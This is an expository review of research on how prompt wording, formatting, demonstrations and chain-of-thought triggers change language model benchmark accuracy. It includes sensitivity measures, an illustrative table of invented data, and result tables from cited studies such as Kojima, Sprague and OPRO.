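# How prompt wording, layout and decomposition change language model performance: the evidence on chain-of-thought and instruction prompting

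## What can vary in a prompt, and three explanations of why it matters

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation or a reply. Two prompts that ask for the same thing can get answers of very different quality. For example, asking a model to work step by step can take it from failing most problems in a maths test to solving most of them. This matters in practice because a test score depends on both the model and the prompt. It also bears on the argument over whether language models reason, since a model that improves when it writes out steps may be reasoning, or it may be following a format learned in training that tends to end in right answers.

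### One word problem, three prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many does he have now? A direct prompt contains the question after a "Q:" and then an empty "A:", and the model immediately gives a number. A zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt adds one sentence, called a trigger phrase, after the "A:". "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no solved examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used the trigger phrase "Let's think step by step". The model then writes that two cans of three make six, and that five and six make eleven, before giving its answer. Those intermediate steps are the chain of thought.

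A few-shot prompt includes solved examples, called demonstrations, before the new question. Here the demonstration is the tennis-ball problem, and the new question, from Wei and colleagues, concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. If the demonstration gives only the answer, 11, the prompt is still a direct one (early papers call this standard prompting), and in their illustration the model answered 27. If the demonstration also includes a rationale, meaning the written steps from 5 balls to 11, it is a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. With this prompt, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer. Wei and colleagues used eight such demonstrations for most of their maths tests.

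A chain of thought may not end in a fixed phrase, so any study that scores free text needs some method of finding the answer, called answer extraction. Kojima and colleagues fed the reasoning steps back to the model with a second prompt, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in the reply.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the model's training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Its datasets deliberately mix many phrasings, so, as *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out, it is odd that a change of phrasing still affects the scores of instruction-tuned models. A reasoning model has had additional training, largely by reinforcement learning (training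 that rewards successful outputs), to write long chains of thought unasked. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both cited in *The Curse of CoT* (2025), are early examples. In such models, training produces much of the effect that the trigger phrase had in 2022.

### What an experimenter can change

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,565 papers to compile a detailed vocabulary for prompts. Four broader categories are enough to sort the experiments by what they change: the wording of the instruction, the layout and order of the prompt, the content of the demonstrations, and the way the prompt splits up the problem.

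A change in wording can be as small as one word. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) compared instructions that differed only in whether they used "excludes" or "lacks". Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of the instruction-tuned model Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grammar to define changes in layout. The grammar keeps the field names ("Passage", "Answer") fixed and varies only capitalization, separators, spacing and the numbering of options, so "(A)" may become "[A]" or a Roman numeral. Two formats count as equivalent only if nothing else differs, so there is very little room for them to differ in meaning. Layout also includes the order in which the same demonstrations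 appear.

The content of the demonstrations is a different kind of variable because it carries information about the task. An experimenter can keep the layout and replace correct steps with wrong ones, or take the examples from a different subject. Decomposition changes the procedure. In least-to-most prompting, which Schulhoff and colleagues describe, the model first lists subproblems without solving them. It then solves them in order, and each answer is added to the prompt before the next subproblem. A chain of thought often breaks up a problem too, but the prompt leaves the division to the model.

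Strictly, prompt sensitivity is a change in results when the prompt changes but the task does not. Rewording and reformatting can test for it, but adding "Let's think step by step" cannot, because it changes the requested output. A bad paraphrase can also change the task. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write their paraphrases, then checked them by hand and rejected about 10% on one benchmark and 16% on another. They still judged hand-checking unnecessary for their method. Bad paraphrases are a greater risk in a study of single questions, because the effect of one looks the same as model instability.

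### Measures of sensitivity

Suppose we ask model X the same four questions using three equivalent prompts, A, B and C. The table below uses invented data to show which answers X gets right. Its last three columns give the accuracy of X and two other models, Y and Z, on the same questions.

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy of X | Accuracy of Y | Accuracy of Z |
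|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% | 75% | 25% |

X's mean accuracy over the prompts is 66.7%. Its spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as the best accuracy minus the worst, is 25 points. Hua and colleagues prefer the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 11.8 points. The choice matters when studies try different numbers of prompts, because adding prompts can widen the spread but never narrow it. A spread over ten formats is therefore not comparable to one over three hundred.

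Rank correlation measures how closely prompts agree on the ranking of models. X leads under prompt A, Y leads under B and C, and Z is third every time. Spearman's coefficient for two prompts is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)), where K is the number of models and d is the change in a model's rank. X and Y each move one place between A and B, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A and C also give 0.5, B and C give 1, and the mean over the three pairs is 0.67. Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's W, which compares all the rankings at once and runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W is 0.78 for the table. Low values mean that the ranking depends partly on the choice of prompt. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's effect on one model correlates only weakly with its effect on another, which can produce such changes in rank.

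Model X has 75% accuracy under both A and B, but switching from A to B changes question 2 from right to wrong and question 4 from wrong to right. These changes cancel out in the accuracy figure, so only a per-question measure detects them. Hua and colleagues count a question as in perfect agreement if every prompt gives the same verdict, right or wrong. Only question 1 in the table meets this condition, so agreement is 25%. In their own data, with twelve prompt templates and human markers, agreement was 73%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds two bounds: the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one wording (100% for X) and the share it gets right under all of them (25%).

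Real models show the same pattern as the table. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and by majority vote over all wordings, but its grade changed on 23% of the questions. Some of those changes may be between a wrong answer and no answer, because the grades included "not attempted". On another factual set, the same model got about 1% of the questions right but its grade changed on 22% of them, so nearly all of those changes must be between wrong answers and no answer. On the maths set GSM8K, which has no third grade, the accuracy of Qwen-3 4B moved by 0.1 points, but different wordings gave conflicting results on 23% of the questions.

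Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, also found that differences on individual questions cancelled out across the full set. They put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o, asking each one a hundred times with the opening "Please answer" and a hundred times with "I order you to answer". The model scored 61 points higher with one opening on one question and 63 points higher with the other opening on another, but there was no significant difference overall. These two gaps are the extremes of 198 comparisons, but they are far too large to be due to chance over a hundred attempts. The researchers repeated each question because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Faghih and colleagues switched off random sampling instead.

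Agreement on whether an answer is correct is also weaker than agreement on the answer itself, because different wrong answers all count as "wrong". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) therefore uses output consistency, the share of items that get the same prediction under different templates. Similarly, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports more than one distinct answer on 15–30% of questions. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) uses normalised entropy to measure how evenly a model's predictions are spread over the possible classes, from 0 if every rephrasing gets the same class to 1 if all classes come up equally often. A yes-or-no question that gets one yes and two noes scores 0.92. Developers can use all three measures on unlabelled data, because none requires a known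 correct answer.

### Teaching, elicitation or imitation

On the teaching account, the demonstrations show the model a way of solving problems, and the model applies it to the new question. Wei and colleagues partly described prompting this way, writing of models that learn from a few examples, though their paper's title uses the word "elicits". This account does not easily explain the effect of the zero-shot prompt "Let's think step by step", which contains no method that a model could learn.

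According to the elicitation account, a prompt brings out an ability that the model already acquired in training. Kojima and colleagues interpreted their zero-shot gains this way. Wang, Min and colleagues extended the account to few-shot prompts in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022). They suggested that a demonstration mainly sets the form of the output, so that the model writes steps in a sensible order and keeps to the question.

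Shao and Cheng (2025) argue in *CoT is Not True Reasoning* that chain-of-thought prompting works through imitation. On their account, the words "step by step" lead the model to produce text that resembles the worked solutions in its training data. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, and its answer tends to be right because worked solutions of that form mostly end in right answers. This explanation does not require the model to apply abstract rules. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

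| Account | Invalid demonstrations | Paraphrase | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Large loss, perhaps to below direct prompting | Little change if the method shown stays the same | Gains if the demonstrations show the method needed |
| Elicitation | Little loss while the steps still signal what kind of output to write | Little change among wordings that all call up the ability | Gains on new problems of a known kind; none where training left no ability |
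| Imitation | Little loss while the format stays familiar | Losses that grow as the wording departs from common training text | Fluent steps and wrong answers |

Wang and colleagues stated what the teaching account predicts for invalid demonstrations before testing it, and found that such demonstrations still produced most of the gain. Shao and Cheng rate an imitator's robustness to phrasing as low to medium, and its success on structurally new problems as low. The other entries are inferences from the accounts, and a defender of an account could contest some of them. For instance, an elicitation theorist can argue that some wordings fail to elicit an ability the model has, which would make paraphrase effects weak evidence against the account.

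Elicitation and imitation are hard to tell apart because both explain the model's performance by what it learned in training. They differ over whether it learned a procedure that works on new material or patterns that work on material similar to its training data. Shao and Cheng give the example of a model that adds three-digit numbers by copying the carrying steps it has seen, and that would fail in a radically different symbol system. But a person who did not know the notation would also fail until someone explained it. A fairer test would put the rules in the prompt and see whether the model can follow them.

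In an early experiment, Wei and colleagues wrote demonstrations in which the steps came after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with direct prompting. They concluded that step-by-step prompts do more than activate knowledge. The result counts against the idea that a rationale merely reminds the model of relevant facts. But it does not rule out the broader elicitation account, since the ability being elicited may be writing steps first and then using them. It does not rule out imitation either, since imitation also needs the steps to come first.

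The same explanation need not hold for every model. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition, in which demonstrations identify a task the model already knows, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. Small models were capable of task recognition, which improved little with model size or more demonstrations, while task learning improved markedly with both. The experiments used labelling tasks, so they apply to chain-of-thought prompting only by analogy, but they make it plausible that a large model does some of each.

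*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by identifying a component of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's internal activity that is associated with reasoning. On GSM8K, "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think" all activated it, some more strongly than a step-by-step instruction did. A prompt that asked the model to restate the problem with "First", "Next" and "Therefore", but without any calculation, activated it less than direct prompting did. Differently worded prompts thus shared an internal effect that the appearance of step-by-step text did not produce, which fits elicitation better than purely superficial imitation. However, because the restatement prompt forbade calculation, a component that merely tracks calculation would have given the same result.

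## Comparisons with and without step-by-step prompts

The most direct way to test a step-by-step prompt is to run the same questions with and without it. Two papers used this design in 2022 to support chain-of-thought prompting. Their results are dated because later models have long surpassed the ones they tested, but most later work followed the same approach.

### The founding results

Wei and colleagues gave models eight solved maths problems as demonstrations, either with hand-written rationales or with the answers alone. They tested five model families, ranging from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps, Google's PaLM 540B solved 17.9% with the answers alone and 56.9% with the rationales. The best earlier result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model to check its answers.

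With step-by-step prompts, models below about 100 billion parameters produced fluent but illogical steps, and their accuracy stayed level or fell. The gains also depended on problem difficulty, and were very small or negative on SingleOp, a set of one-step problems.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought from LaMDA 137B, another Google model, that ended in a right answer. In 48 of them, the steps were correct too. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 had only minor errors, such as a calculation mistake, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings. This association between correct steps and right answers does not alone show that the steps produced the answers, and Wei and colleagues left open whether the model was reasoning.

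Kojima and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with their trigger phrase. They also tested Wei and colleagues' eight demonstrations on the same model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, so the effects of the phrase and the demonstrations can be compared. MultiArith is another set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, no demonstrations | 17.7% | 10.4% |
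| Direct, eight demonstrations | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Trigger phrase, no demonstrations | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight demonstrations with rationales | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Eight examples without steps raised GSM8K accuracy by 5 points, while the trigger phrase alone raised it by 30. The larger gain is hard to explain if step-by-step prompts work by teaching the model a method. Examples with worked steps still beat the phrase by 8 points, so they added something, which could be a method or a clearer template for the output.

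A toy task, joining the last letters of several words, gives a similar contrast. Wei and colleagues' demonstrations contained the whole procedure, and PaLM 540B solved almost every item of the same length as the demonstrations. But a step-by-step prompt with no demonstrations also raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on four-word items from 0.2% to 57.6%.

Kojima and colleagues found no gain on commonsense questions. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. The apparent exception was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each need several facts, where accuracy was 12.7% without the phrase and 54.8% with it. But 12.7% is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that many of the direct replies contained no usable yes or no. When the researchers instead used "The answer is" to ask for the final answer, the direct score rose to 54.3% and the step-by-step score was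 52.3%. The same change cut the gain on a coin-flipping task from 79 points to 34. A badly chosen direct prompt can therefore make step-by-step prompting look much better than it is.

### Which tasks gain

By 2024 many researchers expected written steps to help with any kind of reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, first against the literature and then with their own experiments.

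Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that reported both a chain-of-thought score and a direct score for the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. Where a paper tried several prompts of either kind, they took the best of each. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those that a computer program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Across all the other categories, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without. They did not count even that difference as an advantage, because writing out steps uses more computation. A fair comparison would give direct prompting the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

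Some of the exceptions turned out to involve calculation. The Navigate task, for example, is classified as spatial reasoning, but solving it essentially requires counting steps.

Published comparisons may over-represent tasks on which somebody expected a gain, so the new experiments by Sprague and colleagues are better evidence. They ran 14 models on 20 datasets and checked that the direct prompts produced direct answers. With those prompts, the answer typically began within the first 60 characters of the reply, compared with several hundred characters or more with the step-by-step prompts. The table gives the averages over all models for prompts without demonstrations. "Soft reasoning" means drawing inferences from ordinary prose, such as working out the culprit in a murder mystery.

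| Kind of task | Direct | Step by step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |

In the first three rows, only 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests.

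These runs also showed that the 2022 size threshold for benefiting from step-by-step prompts no longer held. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has less than a tenth of the parameters that had once seemed necessary, but its GSM8K score rose from 18.5% to 85.4% with step-by-step prompting. Smaller models presumably benefit now because of changes in training, which is consistent with both the elicitation and the imitation accounts.

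### The equals sign

Of the 59 significant gains, 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, or its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Both tests supposedly measure knowledge. Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions in both by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply.

For GPT-4o, about 10% of MMLU questions had an equals sign. Step-by-step prompting raised the model's score on the whole test by 4.2 points, and 2.4 of those points came from the questions with an equals sign. The gain was therefore about 23 points on those questions and about 2 points on the rest.

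The paper's introduction attributes "as much as 95%" of the MMLU gain to such questions, which is near the top of a wide range. The share was 10% for Llama 2 7B and 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62% across the 14 models. On MMLU Pro, where roughly 40% of questions are of this kind, the pattern is clearer and the median is about 89%.

Sorting questions partly by whether the reply contains an equals sign could bias the comparison. A model may be more likely to write an equation when it has worked out how to approach the problem, which would put more correct answers in the equals-sign group. The reply also can't be used to decide beforehand whether to ask for steps. Scores by subject avoid these problems and support the same conclusion. With step-by-step prompting, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% on elementary mathematics. Business was among the MMLU Pro subjects that gained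 most, and many of its questions involve calculations about money.

### Planning and execution

To investigate why written steps help with calculation but do little elsewhere, Sprague and colleagues separated planning, which turns the question into a formal specification, from execution, which works through the specification to an answer. The model first wrote a plan, as a Python program for maths or a set of logical formulas for logic. It then either answered immediately or executed the plan in writing. In a third version, an external solver (a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover) executed the plan instead.

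The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO are tests of logic. The ContextHub results here cover only its simpler deductive problems.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
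| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then external solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

A plan on its own added only about 3 points. On both maths sets, most of the gain came when the model wrote out the intermediate results.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that any text resembling a method improves performance. A program is orderly, step-like text, but having one in the model's context barely helped. The text that helped contained the values the model needed for its next step. The gains could still come from imitating a learned format if that format is the worked solution, which training data probably contain far more often than programs followed directly by their output. The experiment cannot settle whether this is the case.

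Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "poor (but universal)" approximation to a symbolic solver. Their detailed results are more mixed. Across four models and five datasets, the solver beat ordinary chain of thought in 12 of 20 cases. It did better with all four models on GSM8K-Hard and on the deductive ContextHub problems, but worse with three of the four on GSM8K and with all four on FOLIO. On FOLIO, between 17% and 47% of the plans the models wrote for the solver would not run, mostly because they broke the rules of the formal language.

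The solver's accuracy also fell, from 94.4% on GSM8K to 68.0% on GSM8K-Hard. An interpreter handles large numbers exactly, so weak arithmetic cannot fully explain why GSM8K-Hard is harder.

### Tasks on which steps lower accuracy

Step-by-step prompting can lower a model's score by making its answers harder for software to extract. In Sprague and colleagues' runs, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 74.9% to 68.5% with step-by-step prompting, while the share of replies from which their software could not extract an answer rose from 1.1% to 8.6%. If the researchers marked those replies wrong, the increase could account for the whole loss.

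Some losses from step-by-step prompting are large or consistent. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and built larger versions to test models. Step-by-step prompting clearly hurt performance on three of the six.

In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them too. Half of the new strings had one letter changed so that they broke the rules, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 87.5% with a direct prompt and 64.4% with a step-by-step one. Most of the other models lost between 2 and 9 points with the step-by-step prompt, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained slightly. In the second task, the model had to pick out a face it had seen earlier from five similar ones. All six models tested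 did worse with the step-by-step prompt, five of them significantly, and GPT-4o dropped from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third task shows most clearly how the harm arises. A model had to learn labels for ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback, going through the list up to 15 times. One feature of the vehicles predicted the label 80% of the time. The licence plate identified each vehicle exactly, so a model could look up the earlier feedback for that plate. With direct prompts, GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get the whole list right. With step-by-step prompts, it needed 12.5 and often never got the whole list right. Its accuracy levelled off at eight vehicles out of ten, the same as it would get by using only the feature that was right 80% of the time.

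When Liu and colleagues firmly instructed the model to match licence plates, it did as well with step-by-step prompting as with direct prompting. So writing steps was not harmful in itself. By default, the model used its steps to look for a general rule, although plain lookup worked better on this task. Those default steps appear to have led the model towards wrong answers, so it is hard to argue that they had no effect.

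Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects on the remaining three tasks. When models had to spot a contradiction between two statements, it raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best score without it, lost 5 points. It had no significant effect on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. It mostly helped models choose the best of four flats from long lists of features, probably because models, unlike people, can reread the whole list.

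Liu and colleagues argue that human failures are a good guide to where models will fail. They compared their 50 results with random draws from 378 of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, and none of 100,000 draws had as large an average loss. This test somewhat overstates the certainty, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and so are not independent. Half the tasks also did not show consistent harm. Human failures seem useful for finding tasks where models may fail, but each task still needs to be tested.

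### Models that write steps unasked

Comparing prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning became harder as models began to write out steps by default. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early case, with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. ChatGPT models worked through the puzzles step by step without any trigger phrase, so the researchers had to tell them to give the shortest possible answer and not explain. Accuracy fell, but the models still solved a large majority of the puzzles.

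Adding "Let's think step by step" helps little when a model already works step by step by default. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the remaining benefit in *Prompting Science Report 2*. Models without special training to reason improved modestly on average, and their answers became more variable. The gains were mainly in models that do not work step by step by default. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20–80% longer.

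A small gain of this kind means that the request for steps has become nearly redundant. It doesn't measure how well the model would do if it wrote no steps at all.

A model may not answer directly even when explicitly asked to. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites cases in which reasoning models did not follow instructions to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer in the prompt and kept reasoning. Liu and colleagues could not turn the steps off in OpenAI's o1-preview, so they used GPT-4o's direct score as the baseline. On a sample of the letter-string problems, o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o 94.0%. This 36-point gap is the largest loss in their abstract, but it compares two different models. GPT-4o's own drop to 62.5% when it wrote steps is better evidence that the steps hurt performance, and it makes them a plausible cause of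 o1-preview's lower score as well.

Some newer models have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off, which makes it possible again to compare a model's answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. The results still depend on the task. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that, with thinking on, a model that directs other tools sometimes did a calculation itself, got it wrong and never called the code tool that it had used correctly with thinking off. Given Sprague and colleagues' results with solvers, this is a real drawback, because the steps replaced a more reliable method.

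Studies have linked longer chains of thought to wrong answers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that incorrect responses used 225% more tokens, but hard problems could cause both the length and the errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports the same association on questions about what other people believe or intend. Its experiments also limited the number of thinking tokens, which reduced the problem. This is better evidence that the extra length caused some of the errors.

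### Which property of the prompt did it

The effect of step-by-step prompting can depend on whether the prompt includes a worked demonstration. In one of Sprague and colleagues' datasets, the model reads a story and allocates people to jobs. Without a demonstration, a step-by-step prompt lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 55.2% to 48.8%. With one worked demonstration, steps raised it from 54.4% to 90.0%. Llama 3.1 70B lost 2 points without the demonstration and gained 26 with it, but Qwen 2 72B lost about 10 in both cases. Sprague and colleagues suspect that the demonstration clarified a complicated final step. If they are right, much of Gemini's 36-point gain came from information about the task. A study that tested only one of the two prompts would not have shown that steps can either help or hurt Gemini on this dataset.

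It is unclear how the steps themselves contribute. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a response, how likely the model was to end with the right answer. With thinking switched on, 61% of responses had a high chance of success from the first step, compared with 24% without it. Responses that started badly and recovered midway explained little of the improvement. The paper concludes that more problems were effectively solved before the response began. But a high chance of success at the first step may only mean that the model reliably writes the steps it needs, and it might still fail without them.

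Comparisons with and without step-by-step prompts show that the prompt changes results, sometimes by more than 60 points, and that the large gains on 2022–2024 models were mostly in maths and symbolic work. But the two conditions differ in several ways: the request for steps, the amount of text the model writes, what that text contains, where the answer appears, how easily software can extract it, and any method that the demonstrations reveal. To find out which of these matter, experiments need to change one and hold the others constant. Wei and colleagues tried a few such controls in 2022, including one in which the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps. The smallest change is to keep the request for steps and alter only its wording.

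## Tests that reword the instruction

Kojima and colleagues tested their own trigger phrase this way, trying sixteen phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. Some phrases encouraged reasoning, some discouraged or misdirected it, and some were unrelated to it. With no phrase, the model scored 17.7%.

| Phrase | Accuracy | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% | encouraging |
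| "First," | 77.3% | encouraging |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% | encouraging |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% | encouraging |
| "Let's be realistic and think step by step." | 70.8% | encouraging |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3% | encouraging |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% | encouraging |
| "Before we dive into the answer," | 55.7% | encouraging |
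| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% | encouraging |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% | misleading |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7% | misleading |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5% | irrelevant |
| "Let's count the number of "a" in the question." | 16.7% | misleading |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% | irrelevant |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1% | irrelevant |
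| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% | misleading |

The meaning of the phrase clearly matters. Every encouraging phrase beat the baseline by at least 28 points, and none of the others beat it by much more than one. The phrase that asks for an incorrect answer begins with the same five words as the best phrase and scored 60 points lower, so those five words are not enough by themselves. (A model that obeyed it perfectly would score about zero, so part of that loss is successful instruction-following.)

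Wording matters too, although the 33-point spread among the encouraging phrases exaggerates its effect because it includes phrases with different meanings, such as "The answer is after the proof" and "Let's think step by step". Scores for phrases that are close in meaning, such as "think step by step" and "splitting it into steps", differ by 6 to 8 points.

The score for "First," is the oddest in the table, because it gives almost no instruction. But Kojima and colleagues put the phrase after the "A:", where the model treats it as the start of its own answer, and an answer that starts with "First," has to go on to a second point. The phrase may therefore work because of the kind of text that usually follows it, which fits the imitation account at least as well as the elicitation account.

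The table covers one model and one dataset. Kojima and colleagues also tested the seven misleading and irrelevant phrases in August 2022, about three months after the rest, through a commercial service whose model could have changed in between. Such a change is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

### Searching for better phrases

If small changes in wording can shift a score by several points, a computer can search for wordings that raise it. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it propose instructions, 50 by default, that might have produced those outputs. It scores each instruction on a small set of training examples, drops the weak ones, and scores the rest on more examples until one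 has the best score.

Zhou and colleagues searched for a better prompt than "Let's think step by step". They collected chains of thought that this phrase had produced and kept those with correct answers, then looked for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made those chains as likely as possible. The search produced a phrase that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the aim is to be certain of a correct answer. On text-davinci-002, the new phrase scored 82.0% on MultiArith, against 78.7% for the original, and 43.0% on GSM8K, against 40.7%.

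In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a longer search called OPRO. At each step, a language model reads three sample problems and the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best. It then writes eight new instructions. A second model, the scorer, tries these on training problems, and the cycle repeats for up to 200 steps. For GSM8K, 3.5% of the training set was enough to guide the search.

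With Google's PaLM 2-L as the scorer, the best phrase was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%, against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". "Break this down" scored 79.9% without mentioning steps. Yang and colleagues picked the phrases they reported by test accuracy, which inflates their scores a little, but probably not enough to explain an 8-point gap on 1,319 test problems.

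The same model gave the sharpest contrast between phrases with similar meanings. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" combines that phrase with Kojima and colleagues' trigger, "Let's think step by step", but scored only 49.4%. That is 22 points lower than the trigger alone, though both phrases ask for step-by-step work.

A phrase that works well on one model may not work as well on another. The table shows GSM8K scores for APE's phrase on the model it came from and on two Google models.

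| Phrase | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| APE's phrase | 43.0% | 58.8% | 65.6% |

APE's phrase was 2 points ahead on its original model, 13 points behind on PaLM 2-L and 1 point ahead on text-bison. PaLM 2-L had no instruction tuning, so the phrase came at the start of its answer, whereas for the instruction-tuned text-bison it came before the question. This may explain some of the difference between the two models' results. Yang and colleagues also tried their own phrases on two other maths datasets, where they again beat the hand-written ones, but this shows transfer between tasks rather than between models.

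*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the search on five models. The phrases it found scored higher than the hand-written "Let's think step by step" on Llama-2 7B and Gemini Pro, but lower on Mistral 7B and on Llama-2 13B and 70B. The search produced the same phrase, "The correlation is present", for Llama-2 7B and 70B. It scored 29.8% on the 7B model, against 24.3% for the hand-written phrase, and 28.0% on the 70B model, against 39.4%.

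"The correlation is present" has nothing to do with a school word problem, so its success on the 7B model counts against the idea that a phrase must encourage reasoning in order to help. It conflicts less with a weaker claim, that each model has its own cues and that phrases which plainly ask for steps are most likely to work across models. Search also finds some cues that are specific to one model and don't work on others.

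### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Kojima and colleagues took their categories from an earlier experiment that had a very different result. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage implies another. Before running any of the reported tests, they wrote more than 30 templates, which are fixed texts placed around the two passages. The model had to answer "yes" or "no".

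| Kind of template | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | asks "Are we justified in saying that" the second passage is true |
| Moderately misleading | asks whether the second passage paraphrases the first |
| Extremely misleading | asks whether the text is sports news |
| Irrelevant | inserts a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Null | adds no text |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Most were fine-tuned on between 4 and 256 labelled examples, while GPT-3 got 16 examples in its prompt. At every number of examples, models learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates slowed some models but not others. With GPT-3, only the null templates did significantly worse than the instructive ones.

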